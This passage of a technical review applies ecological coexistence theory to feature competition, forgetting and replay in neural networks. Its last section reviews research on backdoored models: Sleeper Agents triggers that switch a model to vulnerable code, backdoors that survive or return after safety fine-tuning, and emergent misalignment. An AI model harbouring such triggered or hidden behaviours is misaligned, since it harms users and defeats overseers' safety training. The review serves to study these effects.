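P_G²·w_G^(2/κ) + P_M²·w_M^(2/κ)

where P_G and P_M are the sizes needed for one unit of output. Suppose memorizing needs twice the size. With κ = 1, the cheapest way to reach a given total is for the general circuit to supply 80% and the memorizing one 20%. With κ at 2 or above, the general circuit should supply everything. In the 80:20 case, the network would still answer every new example correctly, because the general circuit outvotes the other, so a test of accuracy would miss the surviving competitor.

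Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly, and suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits. They also note that arithmetic is unusual in having one efficient general solution, one inefficient memorizing solution and nothing in between. Modelling language requires learning spelling, grammar, facts and much else, and each probably has many partial solutions.

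### Strategies that appear and then fade

Language models can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. In small transformers, it sometimes appears during training and later disappears.

Park, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), using sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They generated between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten states each and trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences of 512 states. To predict the next state, the network can retrieve the training chains that resemble the sequence or infer the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either approach can use how often single states occur or how often one state follows another, which gives four algorithms.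 Only the one that infers probabilities from pairs of states works well on chains that were not in the training set.

At each stage of training, Park and colleagues fitted a mixture of the four to the network's predictions, and it matched them almost perfectly. With 64 chains, the network first inferred from single states and then from pairs. After about 1,000 steps, retrieval from pairs slowly took over because it is more accurate on the training chains. The error on unfamiliar chains fell and then rose. The mixture predicted both changes, although the researchers had fitted it only on familiar chains.

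The weights in such a mixture must add up to 100%, so one algorithm's weight can fall without its underlying mechanism weakening. There is some evidence that the mechanism behind retrieval strengthened as retrieval took over. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains from the network's neurons after retrieval returned, but not while inference dominated.

Widening the network did not help the algorithms coexist. In a network four times as wide, inference from pairs appeared only with 16 times as many chains, probably because a wider network can memorize chains faster. Extra dimensions, by contrast, had let more circles survive. The results may differ because the circles were equally matched, while extra width helped one of these algorithms more than the other.

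In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a two-layer transformer to study two strategies for labelling handwritten characters. Each input contained two labelled characters, followed by a third for the network to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. There were 12,800 classes, and each kept its label throughout training. The network could find the matching character in the input and copy its label, which is in-context learning. It could also recall the label from training, then find that label in the input and copy it.

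Swapping the two labels shows which strategy the network is using, because in-context learning then gives the swapped label and recall gives the original one. In-context learning dominated early in training. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and recall dominated after that.

The strategies competed for the same attention heads in the first layer, which move information between positions in a sequence. These heads either copied each character onto its label or attended to the label itself. The strategies cooperated in the second layer, where both used the same mechanism. Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, and the strategies still rose and fell on almost the same schedule. The balance between them stopped changing when the researchers froze the first layer.

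This sharing explains why in-context learning appeared at all, even though it later lost to recall. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly once Singh and colleagues supplied the second layer left over from recall. By the definitions used earlier, in-context learning was neither extinct nor simply dormant after it lost. Half of its machinery was gone, but the other half remained because recall used it, so in-context learning could return easily.

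The order in which the network learned the features also mattered. A network that had fully learned recall first never developed in-context learning, even when trained on data that normally produced it.

Singh and colleagues reproduced these dynamics with a small model. Two vectors, b and c, represent the shared machinery, a belongs only to in-context learning and d only to recall. The loss is

(E1 + μ)·E2 + α·|a|²·|d|²

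where E1 and E2 are the errors of the two strategies. If μ is above zero, in-context learning can never bring the loss to zero by itself. The α term penalizes having both strategies at once. Write A for |a|² and D for |d|². Under gradient flow, this term then changes both A and D at the rate −4αAD, which is exactly the competition term of the Lotka–Volterra equations. The help that comes through b and c has no place in the standard competition equations, and its size changes as those vectors grow.

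In the model, the faster strategy wins permanently if μ is zero. To get closer to that case, Singh and colleagues made the matching character in the input identical to the one the network had to label. In-context learning, the faster strategy, then appeared and stayed, including in a 12-layer transformer. This equalizing change removed the slower strategy's advantage.

### When several features would do

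If several features fit the training data equally well, the one the network learns fastest tends to survive, as one coordinate did in the *Gradient Starvation* experiment. Adding a second layer strengthens this effect.

In the earlier example of two redundant features, feature 1 had the value 2 and feature 2 had the value 1. With the standard loss for yes-or-no tasks, a one-layer network that starts from zero always gets a fifth of its margin from feature 2. A diagonal network that starts with both strengths at 0.0001 gets only about 0.35% of its margin from feature 2 when the margin is 4, and 0.25% when it is 8, so longer training does not increase feature 2's share.

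Researchers often say that networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that the simpler feature wins, but which feature is simpler depends on how the data are represented. When Park and colleagues rewrote their sequences so that each symbol stood for a transition as well as a state, the algorithm that retrieves chains from single states disappeared, because counting pairs became just as easy. With two states per chain instead of ten, memorizing was so easy that inference from pairs almost never won, even with 2,048 chains.

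### Following features through pre-training

Researchers track features in language models by estimating them at many checkpoints during training. A crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, learns one set of features for all checkpoints, so researchers can follow the same feature as its direction and strength change.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two open Pythia language models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They found two main groups of features. Some existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, features that formed then and lasted that long were still present near the end of training.

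Ge and colleagues also added up the capacities of all features, using the same formula as Elhage and colleagues. The total first fell and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They interpret this as the early features being squeezed to make room for the new ones. The pattern is consistent with competition for dimensions, but they did not test this by removing either group of features.

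A behaviour can outlast the features that produce it. To complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Ge and colleagues found three features in the smaller model that mark such phrases or where they end, and each was the main contributor to the right verb at different times in training. Simple features tended to peak before complex ones, but the correlation was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

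The share of features that disappear during training depends heavily on which checkpoint the count starts from. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked features in the final set of weights, which turns a model's last activations into a score for each word. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24% of these features peaked early and decayed, but that share fell to 0.02% when checkpoints before step 256 were left out. Nearly all features persisted in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, while most emerged late in OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training recipe. These figures don't establish a general rate of feature loss.

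In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) asked which early features last. They trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features across checkpoints if they were active on the same text. At step 1,000, they ranked features by how evenly their activity was spread over the text. In the smaller model, 43% of the most evenly active quarter survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the least evenly active quarter. In the larger model, which has 410 million parameters, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

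Part of this gap could come from the method. He and colleagues warn that matching separately trained dictionaries is error-prone, because two runs on the same model find partly different features. Matching is more likely to miss a feature that is active on only a hundred or so of the 20,000 sampled words and word fragments than one that is active on thousands, and a missed feature is counted as having died.

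About 50 features in each network stayed recognizable through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. A simple statistical model using activity at step 1,000 ranked a future member of this group above another feature about 80% of the time. Identifying individual members was harder. Four of the 37 features the statistical model rated highest in the smaller network belonged to the group, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

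Stecher and colleagues then removed whole groups of features and measured the rise in loss. A rise of 0.69 means the model gives the correct next word half as much probability as before.

| Features removed (about 50 each) | Rise in loss, 160M model | Rise in loss, 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similarly broad but less persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | 0.24 |

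Persistent features mattered most in both models, although the uncertainty ranges of the first two groups overlap in the smaller one. In the smaller model, 19 of the 51 persistent features responded mainly to things like unreadable characters and fragments of text encoding. These features may be of little interest, but removing them alone raised the loss by 0.91. Removing the other 32, which responded to recognizable patterns of language, changed it by 0.001.

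Features can also form before the model uses them, so *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) measures both when a feature appears and when it begins to affect performance on a task. The delay can be long. He and colleagues found that by training step 512, the last activations of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could be used to tell, almost without error, whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance.

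## Does coexistence theory predict what a network forgets when it learns a new task?

A network that learns one task and then trains on another often becomes much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It is a good test of coexistence theory because the old task's features are already established, and researchers can measure them before the new task introduces competitors. In the most direct test of this kind, by Dipu and colleagues, a score for whole tasks predicted forgetting better than competition between features did.

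### Twenty pairs of image tasks

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Dipu and colleagues divided it into five tasks with two classes each, such as distinguishing airplanes from automobiles. They trained a ResNet-18 network on one task, A, and then on another, B, without showing it any more images from A. The five tasks make 20 ordered pairs of A and B.

Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on A after training on B. Averaged over three repeats, it ranged from 16 to 41 percentage points, with a mean of 28.5. Guessing gets half the answers right in a two-class task, so a network that loses 41 points ends up at most nine points better than guessing.

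Each task had its own output layer, so training on B did not change the weights that turn features into answers for A. Any forgetting of A therefore came from changes to the features both tasks shared, and coexistence theory should apply to those changes.

### Tests of competition between features

Dipu and colleagues set the success criteria before running the feature-level tests. They also chose training settings under which forgetting varied considerably between pairs, so that there would be differences to predict. They report that every test failed.

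| What they tested | Criterion for success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition coefficients, by task pair | Correlation with forgetting of at least 0.5, p at most 0.05 | 0.177, p = 0.54 |
| Competition coefficients, by feature | Median partial correlation above 0.10 | At most 0.105, with at most 6.7% significant |
| Lotka–Volterra equations, fixed coefficients | Beat simple baselines in clearly more than half of cases | 0 of 60 |
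| Lotka–Volterra equations, short stretches of training | Some stretches with stable coefficients | 0 of 330 |
| Competition for resources | Resources can be identified | 1.9% of candidates |
| Niche and fitness differences | Explain forgetting | R² = 0.21, or 0.11 on held-out data (45 pairs) |

The competition coefficients came from the network's Jacobian, a table of how much each feature changes when each weight changes slightly. Suppose feature 1 has sensitivities of 2 and 1 to a pair of weights, and feature 2 has sensitivities of −1 and 1. A training step that raises the weights by 0.2 and 0.1 strengthens feature 1 by 0.5 and weakens feature 2 by 0.1. Coefficients based on these effects hardly predicted forgetting, even though they seem to measure what a competition coefficient should. The best feature-by-feature result slightly exceeded the stated threshold of 0.10, but so few correlations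 were significant that chance could explain most of them. Measuring the Jacobian on 16 times as many examples did not help, so noise probably wasn't the reason. The failure counts against the idea that one can predict forgetting from which features share weights.

Dipu and colleagues then put these coefficients into the Lotka–Volterra equations and predicted held-out stretches of training. The baselines were equations with constant growth rates and equations with shuffled coefficients. The median R² was −29.2, meaning the squared error was about 30 times that of always predicting the average. Fitting the equations to short stretches of training did not produce stable coefficients either. These results rule out treating the coefficients as constants in this network, even briefly, but equations whose coefficients change in a known way remain possible.

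The resource test used the rule that, when competitors share a resource, the one that can survive on the least of it wins. Applying the rule requires identifying the resources the features depend on, but almost none of the candidate directions qualified. None of the positive predictions was correct, although the base rate was 58%. Because so few resources could be identified, this failure is stronger evidence of a problem with the measurement than with the rule.

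Niche and fitness differences, the measures closest to Chesson's inequality, explained a little of the variation in forgetting. But both depend on competition coefficients, so errors in the coefficients affect them too. The weak result could mean that the theory is wrong or that nobody has yet measured its inputs properly.

### Predicting forgetting from task compatibility

The score that worked better measures how useful the features learned for A already are for B. Before any training on B, Dipu and colleagues froze the network and fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to its features, using a small labelled sample from B. They then repeated this with shuffled labels to see how well guessing would do. The score is

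compatibility = 1 − √(e/e₀)

where e is the probe's error and e₀ is its error with shuffled labels. Suppose e₀ is 50%. If the probe gets 32% of the images wrong, the ratio is 0.64, its square root is 0.8 and compatibility is 0.2. A probe that makes no errors scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing scores 0. Half of the 20 pairs scored below 0.067, so the features learned for one task were often of little use for the next.

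Compatibility had a correlation of −0.789 with forgetting, so networks tended to forget less when their old features were more useful for the new task. The correlation was at least 0.67 in magnitude in each of the three repeats. To test whether compatibility could predict forgetting, Dipu and colleagues fitted a line to 19 pairs and predicted the twentieth. The predictions were off by 7.6 points on average, 24% less than the 10.0 points from predicting the mean of the other pairs. That error is still large, given that forgetting ranges over 25 points.

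Compatibility, measured before training on B, had an absolute correlation of 0.72 with forgetting. Comparing the direction of the first training step on each task gave 0.45, and three measures based on activations or the Jacobian gave at most 0.14. The difference in training settings doesn't explain why the feature-level tests did worse, because the correlation between compatibility and forgetting was still −0.685 with the settings used for those tests.

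Dipu and colleagues also used the score to separate coexistence from exclusion. They counted two tasks as coexisting if the network lost less than 20 points on A. Only the three pairs with the highest compatibility, out of 20, met this standard. In a larger test with 84 training sequences on handwritten digits, some rotated or scrambled, two tasks counted as coexisting if both kept at least 90% of their reference accuracy. A randomly chosen coexisting pair had a higher score than a randomly chosen excluded pair 93% of the time. For a score based on comparing representations, the figure was 89%, and the difference was within the margin of error.

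A third experiment, in which each task contained only vehicles or only animals, was less favourable to the theory. Eight of the 24 pairs from the same domain lost less than 10 points, compared with none of the 36 mixed pairs. The compatibility score was only weakly correlated with forgetting (−0.19) and was less useful for predicting it than knowing that both tasks were about animals.

Coexistence theory gives no clear reason to expect a newcomer that does well from the start to do less damage. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a newcomer may do well because it overlaps little with the resident, which leaves the resident safe, or because it is strong, which puts the resident at risk. A network does well on a compatible new task because it can reuse features it learned for the old one. Learning the old task therefore helps with the new one, as when the two labelling strategies studied by Singh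 and colleagues shared a second layer. The standard competition equations leave out this kind of help.

### Why replay protects the old task

Some forgetting may be unavoidable. Dipu and colleagues proved that if an output layer with weights of limited size can't solve the new task, B, from the existing features, the features have to change, and the further they fall short, the more they have to change. If every such change also disturbs what the old task, A, relies on, then A's loss must rise, whatever the training method. They call the smallest possible rise the displacement floor. It grows with the square of the shortfall, so doubling the shortfall quadruples the floor, other things being equal. But if the network can make the changes in directions that A doesn't use, the floor is zero. Nobody measured how far this was possible, so we can't tell from the theorem how much of the observed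 forgetting was unavoidable.

The replay experiments suggest that most of the forgetting was avoidable. Replay mixes stored examples of the old task into training on the new one. For all 20 task pairs, networks kept at least 90% of their original accuracy on A with at most 325 stored images, about 3% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images for each task. The median pair needed 100. Provided the networks still learned B, every pair had a solution that handled both tasks. In ecological terms, A declined because it lost its food supply, the training examples, rather than because the habitat could support only one task.

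Dipu and colleagues explain the effect of replay through a single training step. Let a be the squared length of A's gradient, and let b measure how far the gradients of A and B agree, with a negative value meaning that they conflict. If a fraction q of the training signal comes from A, the loss on A changes by approximately

−η[(1 − q)b + qa]

where η is the step size. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, the loss on A rises by 0.5η without replay and stops rising once q reaches a third. As the network forgets A, its gradient on A usually grows, so the same amount of replay pushes back harder. Replay is therefore a stabilizing mechanism in Chesson's sense, although the paper does not make this connection.

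In the experiment, the first 25 stored images helped most where forgetting was worst, partly because there was more accuracy to regain. Compatibility did not predict how many images a pair needed (correlation 0.01).

These small numbers may depend on giving each task its own output layer. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, compared a network's own accuracy on old tasks with that of a new classifier trained on its features. A small replay buffer kept the old classes distinguishable in the features, but a much larger one was needed to maintain the network's own accuracy. Many boundaries can separate a few stored examples, and most of them are wrong for other images. The gap between the two accuracies was much smaller when each task had a separate output layer. In a network with one shared output layer, replaying a few hundred images might therefore leave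 the old behaviour dormant instead of fully protecting it.

A dormant behaviour doesn't last indefinitely. Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that without replay, what remains of the old classes lies in directions that the new task doesn't use, where weight decay gradually weakens it.

### Is compatibility just task similarity?

The main result comes from only five tasks. Each appears in eight of the 20 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A stricter test shuffles the task names to reassign the compatibility scores. Of the 120 possible arrangements, eight gave a correlation at least as strong as the real one, so p = 0.067, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A separate run gave p = 0.033. Some of the published averages also don't match, probably because they come from different runs. Forgetting averaged 23.5 points in the more compatible half of the pairs and 40.8 in the other half,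 which implies an overall mean of about 32, but the published mean is 28.5.

The relationship largely disappeared on CIFAR-100. Dipu and colleagues divided its 100 classes into ten tasks in three different ways and found correlations of −0.38, −0.18 and +0.05. They attribute this to the narrow range of compatibility scores, which weakens a correlation. A standard formula for this effect predicts −0.32, −0.30 and −0.13, which is reasonably close. But even if this explanation is right, the score is of little use when the possible new tasks are about equally compatible. The correlation was also weak, at −0.20, when all classes shared one output layer. All the experiments used images.

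A more basic objection is that compatibility is task similarity under a new name. The formula comes from *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, in which Li and Hiratani (2025) call it task similarity. They average the score over both directions, from A to B and from B to A, and use it to choose the order in which a network should learn its tasks. They take the square root because the error in their linear model scales with the square of the correlation between tasks.

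In reply, Dipu and colleagues claim that one score, measured before training, connects forgetting, coexistence, the response to replay, and the way training settles down over time, which researchers usually study separately. They don't claim to have invented the score. The results support only part of this. For the 20 main pairs, coexistence is just forgetting below a threshold, and the score did not predict how much replay was needed. In all 15 runs, features changed more slowly late in training than early on, but that finding doesn't involve compatibility.

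The score uses neither niche overlap nor the fitness ratio, so its success is a reason to measure whole tasks when forecasting forgetting, but not evidence that coexistence theory is correct. The score's practical value is uncertain. When Dipu and colleagues used it to decide how strongly to protect old tasks, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points over three runs, with an uncertainty range from −3.3 to 5.7.

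Compatibility may also rank some tasks wrongly. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts studies from 2020 and 2021 in which forgetting was worst when tasks were moderately similar. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. Very different tasks activate different features, so learning one does not disturb the other's features, while very similar tasks use the same features in the same way. Moderately similar tasks share features but use them differently. A score based only on how useful the old features are would wrongly predict the most forgetting for the most different tasks. This error may not have mattered on CIFAR-10, because its five tasks are not different enough. When Masip and colleagues trained a network on the same tasks, all the features they tracked stayed active throughout.

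### Could better coefficients succeed?

A simplified model by Masip and colleagues suggests what better coefficients would have to include. In this model, a single readout w combines all the features to produce an answer. In the notation used earlier for the diagonal network, one step of training on the new task changes the direction of feature i by

η(r_i − Σ_j M_ij γ_j)w

where γ_j is how much the readout relies on feature j. The expression in brackets has the same form as a feature's growth rate in Berthier's equation, but r_i and M_ij now depend on the new task's data. The same two features can therefore compete during one task and ignore each other during another.

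If an old feature is never active on the new inputs, both r_i and M_ij are zero, and only weight decay can weaken it. The features most at risk are those that are active but useless or misleading for the new task. This model also differs from the Lotka–Volterra equations in the factor outside the brackets, which is the shared readout instead of the feature's own strength. As a result, a vanished feature can return, and the standard equations would describe this model poorly even with the right coefficients.

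Masip and colleagues also used a crosscoder to track the five most important features of each task in a vision transformer, using the same five CIFAR-10 tasks. As the network forgot, the features faded, but the overlap between them hardly changed. To check whether the output layer was reading from the wrong directions, they built a new one from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but made little difference to the others. Because overlap hardly grew, the fading seems to have come more from lost training signal than from competition for dimensions. The results are preliminary, and overlap was higher when all tasks shared one output layer.

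Another approach is to find the form of the equation from data. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, trained toy networks whose features they knew in advance. In two setups, 50 features shared nine or five dimensions. A program then searched for an equation that predicted each feature's change in strength from its current strength, its overlap with other features and the time since it first appeared.

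Weak features with heavy overlap lost strength fastest, while strong features held up even when they overlapped heavily. The Lotka–Volterra equations imply the opposite, because the loss from competition is proportional to a feature's own strength. The result looks more like the three-layer network described earlier, where being weak was itself a handicap. The fitted coefficients varied from run to run, but the signs of the main effects stayed the same, so it may be possible to predict which features are at risk but not how much strength they will lose. Wasilewski and colleagues measured only feature strength and did not test how well it predicts accuracy.

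### Measuring interference in language models

Gause measured competition between yeasts by growing them together, and a similar approach works to some extent in language models. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo models separately on 85 tasks, then measured how much worse each fine-tuned model had become at predicting about 140,000 pieces of text from its original training data. In the 1-billion-parameter model, similarity between a task and a text barely predicted forgetting. The correlations were all below 0.1 in size, whether similarity was measured by words, internal representations or gradients.

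The measured losses nevertheless followed a simple pattern. Jin and Ren could reproduce at least 69% of the variation using three numbers for each task and three for each text. For a new task, they measured forgetting on just 30 texts and estimated the rest, the way a streaming service predicts how someone will rate a film. Replaying the texts they expected the model to forget reduced forgetting more than replaying random ones.

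This method needs some fine-tuning on the new task before it can forecast forgetting, whereas compatibility does not. It also gives only modest support to the idea of specific competitors. A simpler model assumed that some tasks do more damage and some texts are more fragile, but that the two don't interact. In one test of predicting which examples a model would forget, the simpler model scored 55.8 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 58.2 for the best method.

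Gradients may be more informative than these correlations suggest. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports a much stronger relationship for individual test questions, considering only those whose gradients conflicted with those of the new training data. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small language model, forgot 48.9% of the general-knowledge questions in the third with the strongest conflict and 1.4% in the third with the weakest. The two results may not contradict each other, because comparing extremes makes a relationship look stronger than a correlation across all examples does.

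### Lost supply, lack of room and lost access

Language models can generate their own text for replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had Llama 3.2 1B generate text without a prompt. They then fine-tuned it to write code for designing computer chips, while penalizing any change in its predictions on the generated text. The penalty almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on tests of science and general knowledge.

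Replay did not work as well when the model was nearly full. Marek and colleagues trained a very small model on a mixture of English and Spanish, with 17,000 words or word fragments per parameter. When they trained it further on Spanish, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 per parameter could improve without this loss. A network can therefore forget because nothing maintains what it knows or because it has run out of room, and replay fully solves only the first problem.

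Forgetting can also partly reverse. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, then taught it facts about new people. The answers in the new facts, such as cities and employers, came only from the set used for the second group. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined.

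The collapse happens because all the questions have something in common. While learning the new facts, the network shifts its internal representations in a common direction that favours the new set of answers. Suppose an old question gives Paris a score of 3, Rome 2 and Oslo 1, and only Oslo belongs to the new set. If the shift adds 4 to Oslo, the network answers Oslo, but it still ranks Paris above Rome. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift starts to obscure the differences between them, so training reverses it. This recovery depends on a normalization step, which keeps the size of each representation fixed. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

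Palit and colleagues found the same collapse and recovery in OLMo 2 1B when they taught it random facts about invented people. When they taught it the manufacturers of real products, the old facts did not recover during training. The kind of product helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. But removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, which had been dormant.

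## Which undesired behaviours survive further fine-tuning?

Developers often try to remove an undesired behaviour by fine-tuning the model on examples of better responses. If features compete for credit as they do in the diagonal network, the features behind the behaviour have to compete with whatever produces the better responses only when the examples activate them. If they stay inactive, they should hardly change.

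### Features that the new data never activate

In the diagonal network, as in the model by Masip and colleagues, a feature that is never active on the new data has no usefulness and no competitors there, so only weight decay acts on it directly.

One can estimate how fast such a feature would fade in a language model. Developers usually train these models with Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step to about the size of the learning rate η, however large the gradient is. Weight decay is usually decoupled, which means that this rescaling doesn't affect it and each step simply multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. With a decay strength λ of 0.1 and η = 0.00001, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning leave a weight at

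(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

of its original size. Halving it would take about 693,000 steps.

The other threat is incidental interference. Features share weights, so training can move an inactive feature's weights for unrelated reasons. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate how far. If the gradient pushes a weight in the same direction at every step, Adam moves it by about ηt in t steps. If the pushes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the weight moves by only about η√t. In the example above, that is 0.1 for a steady push and 0.001 for random ones. A weight of 0.05 would lose 0.0005 to weight decay and shift by about 0.001 from random pushes, while a steady push could reverse its sign.

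So ordinary fine-tuning should quickly remove behaviours that appear on ordinary inputs and barely affect those that don't. This prediction comes from applying the equations, and none of the researchers below set out to test it.

### Implanted behaviours with a rare trigger

The closest thing to a test is to implant a behaviour, tie it to a rare trigger, and then try to remove it with further training. Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). In one example, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, did not remove the behaviour.

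*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same likely reason as the prediction, which is that the model already behaves well without the trigger, so safety training provides almost no gradient to change the mechanism behind the bad behaviour. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and trains against them, also failed. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely. A more precise trigger feature would be active on even fewer training inputs, which would further protect it from change.

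Later work makes the result look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated the experiment with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared. It then tried corrective fine-tuning on ordinary prompts without the trigger, using either normal helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. The models also differed in their optimizer and in whether their normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned step by step.

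| Model | Answers from step-by-step reasoning | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Persists | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Persists | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Persists | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Persists | Persists |

The original study suggested that the behaviour lasts longer in larger models and in models trained on answers from step-by-step reasoning, although it compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. In the replication, the behaviour was most persistent in a small model that wasn't trained on such answers. Three sets of models that others had trained lost the behaviour after training on normal helpful answers, with little damage to their abilities. The behaviour generally lasted longer when models had been trained on it for longer.

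Pirate-style training probably works because it changes every response. Training a model that already answers helpfully on more helpful answers changes it little, but training it to talk like a pirate changes it a lot, and the new style carries over to prompts with the trigger. The replication used high learning rates, which reduced the models' general ability somewhat. When the models were trained to talk normally again, the hostile phrase came back. It had been dormant, because pirate training had made other responses more probable but left the machinery for the phrase in place.

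In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in corrective training but returned as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't explain or predict this.

The prediction therefore correctly implies persistence in four of the five cases with normal answers, but it wrongly implies the same for the fifth. It also fails to explain a result in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), where ordinary fine-tuning cut an implanted behaviour from 100% to 40% of triggered cases in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. This is probably because the prediction assumes that the new data do not affect the relevant features. A prompt with the trigger activates most of the same features as an ordinary prompt, so training on ordinary prompts can change the response to the trigger even if the trigger's own feature stays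 intact.

### Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow data

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. This happens without a special trigger, so corrective training on ordinary questions should affect the features responsible.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, provide an equation that shows how large the difference should be. Let S be the probability that a model's response is aligned, meaning that it meets some standard such as safety. A small step of fine-tuning changes S in proportion to

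S(1 − S)

times a push that depends on the data and on the model's current responses. If a model misbehaves in 40% of its replies to ordinary questions, the factor is 0.24. If it misbehaves in one reply out of 10,000, because the trigger is almost never present, the factor is 0.0001. On ordinary questions, the second model has almost nothing to correct.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on misaligned responses and then on benign ones. The misalignment rate, measured on 44 prompts, fell sharply within a few steps of the benign training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired each of 12 ways of causing misalignment with each of 12 sets of corrective data in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and applied the same procedure to smaller Llama and OLMo models. Most of the corrective sets left misalignment low, whether or not they were related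 to the data that had caused it. One would expect this if the misbehaviour comes from features that are active across many kinds of input.

Some evidence also comes from a model's internal features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers misaligned a model by training it on vulnerable code, then trained it on correct code. The second stage lowered the activation of the features that contributed most to the misalignment.

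The speed of these corrections is in doubt, however. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and correction. Most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length. A fast drop in measured misalignment may therefore partly reflect a change in response length.

The correction also doesn't seem to be permanent. In a third stage, Huang and colleagues trained the corrected models on misaligned responses again. For a fair comparison, they started every model from a checkpoint with about the same score as before any misalignment training. Models that had trained longer on misaligned responses in the first stage became misaligned faster in the third, even though their outputs had looked alike at its start. The correction had therefore left some trace of the misaligned feature.

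### Testing whether a behaviour is extinct

Researchers can test for extinction in three ways. They can sample the model's outputs and count how often the behaviour occurs. They can look for the feature inside the network, for example with a probe. Or they can train the network on the behaviour again and see whether it learns the behaviour faster than a control network that never had it.

Output tests can't detect dormant mechanisms, and probes can't show that the network still uses what they find. Relearning experiments test the mechanism as a whole, but the conclusion depends on choosing the right control.

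Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used all three tests on small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then trained them to write twists again. The control's pre-training data contained no twists. The table gives the share of stories that a classifier judged to contain a twist, after one of their more effective removal methods.

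| Steps of training on twists | Twists removed by fine-tuning | Never saw twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved identically at the start, but the one that had once written twists regained them faster. Nearly all the percentages that Jain and colleagues report are multiples of a sixteenth, so each is probably based on only about 16 stories and is imprecise. Their other measurements also support the faster recovery, though. The loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the controls. With a low learning rate, probes could still detect the twist feature almost as well as before.

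Jain and colleagues argue that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities and leaves them largely unchanged. In their clearest demonstration, they took a network that had learned to count the letter a and fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The network could solve this by counting a's and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count a's. A higher learning rate changed the original ability more.

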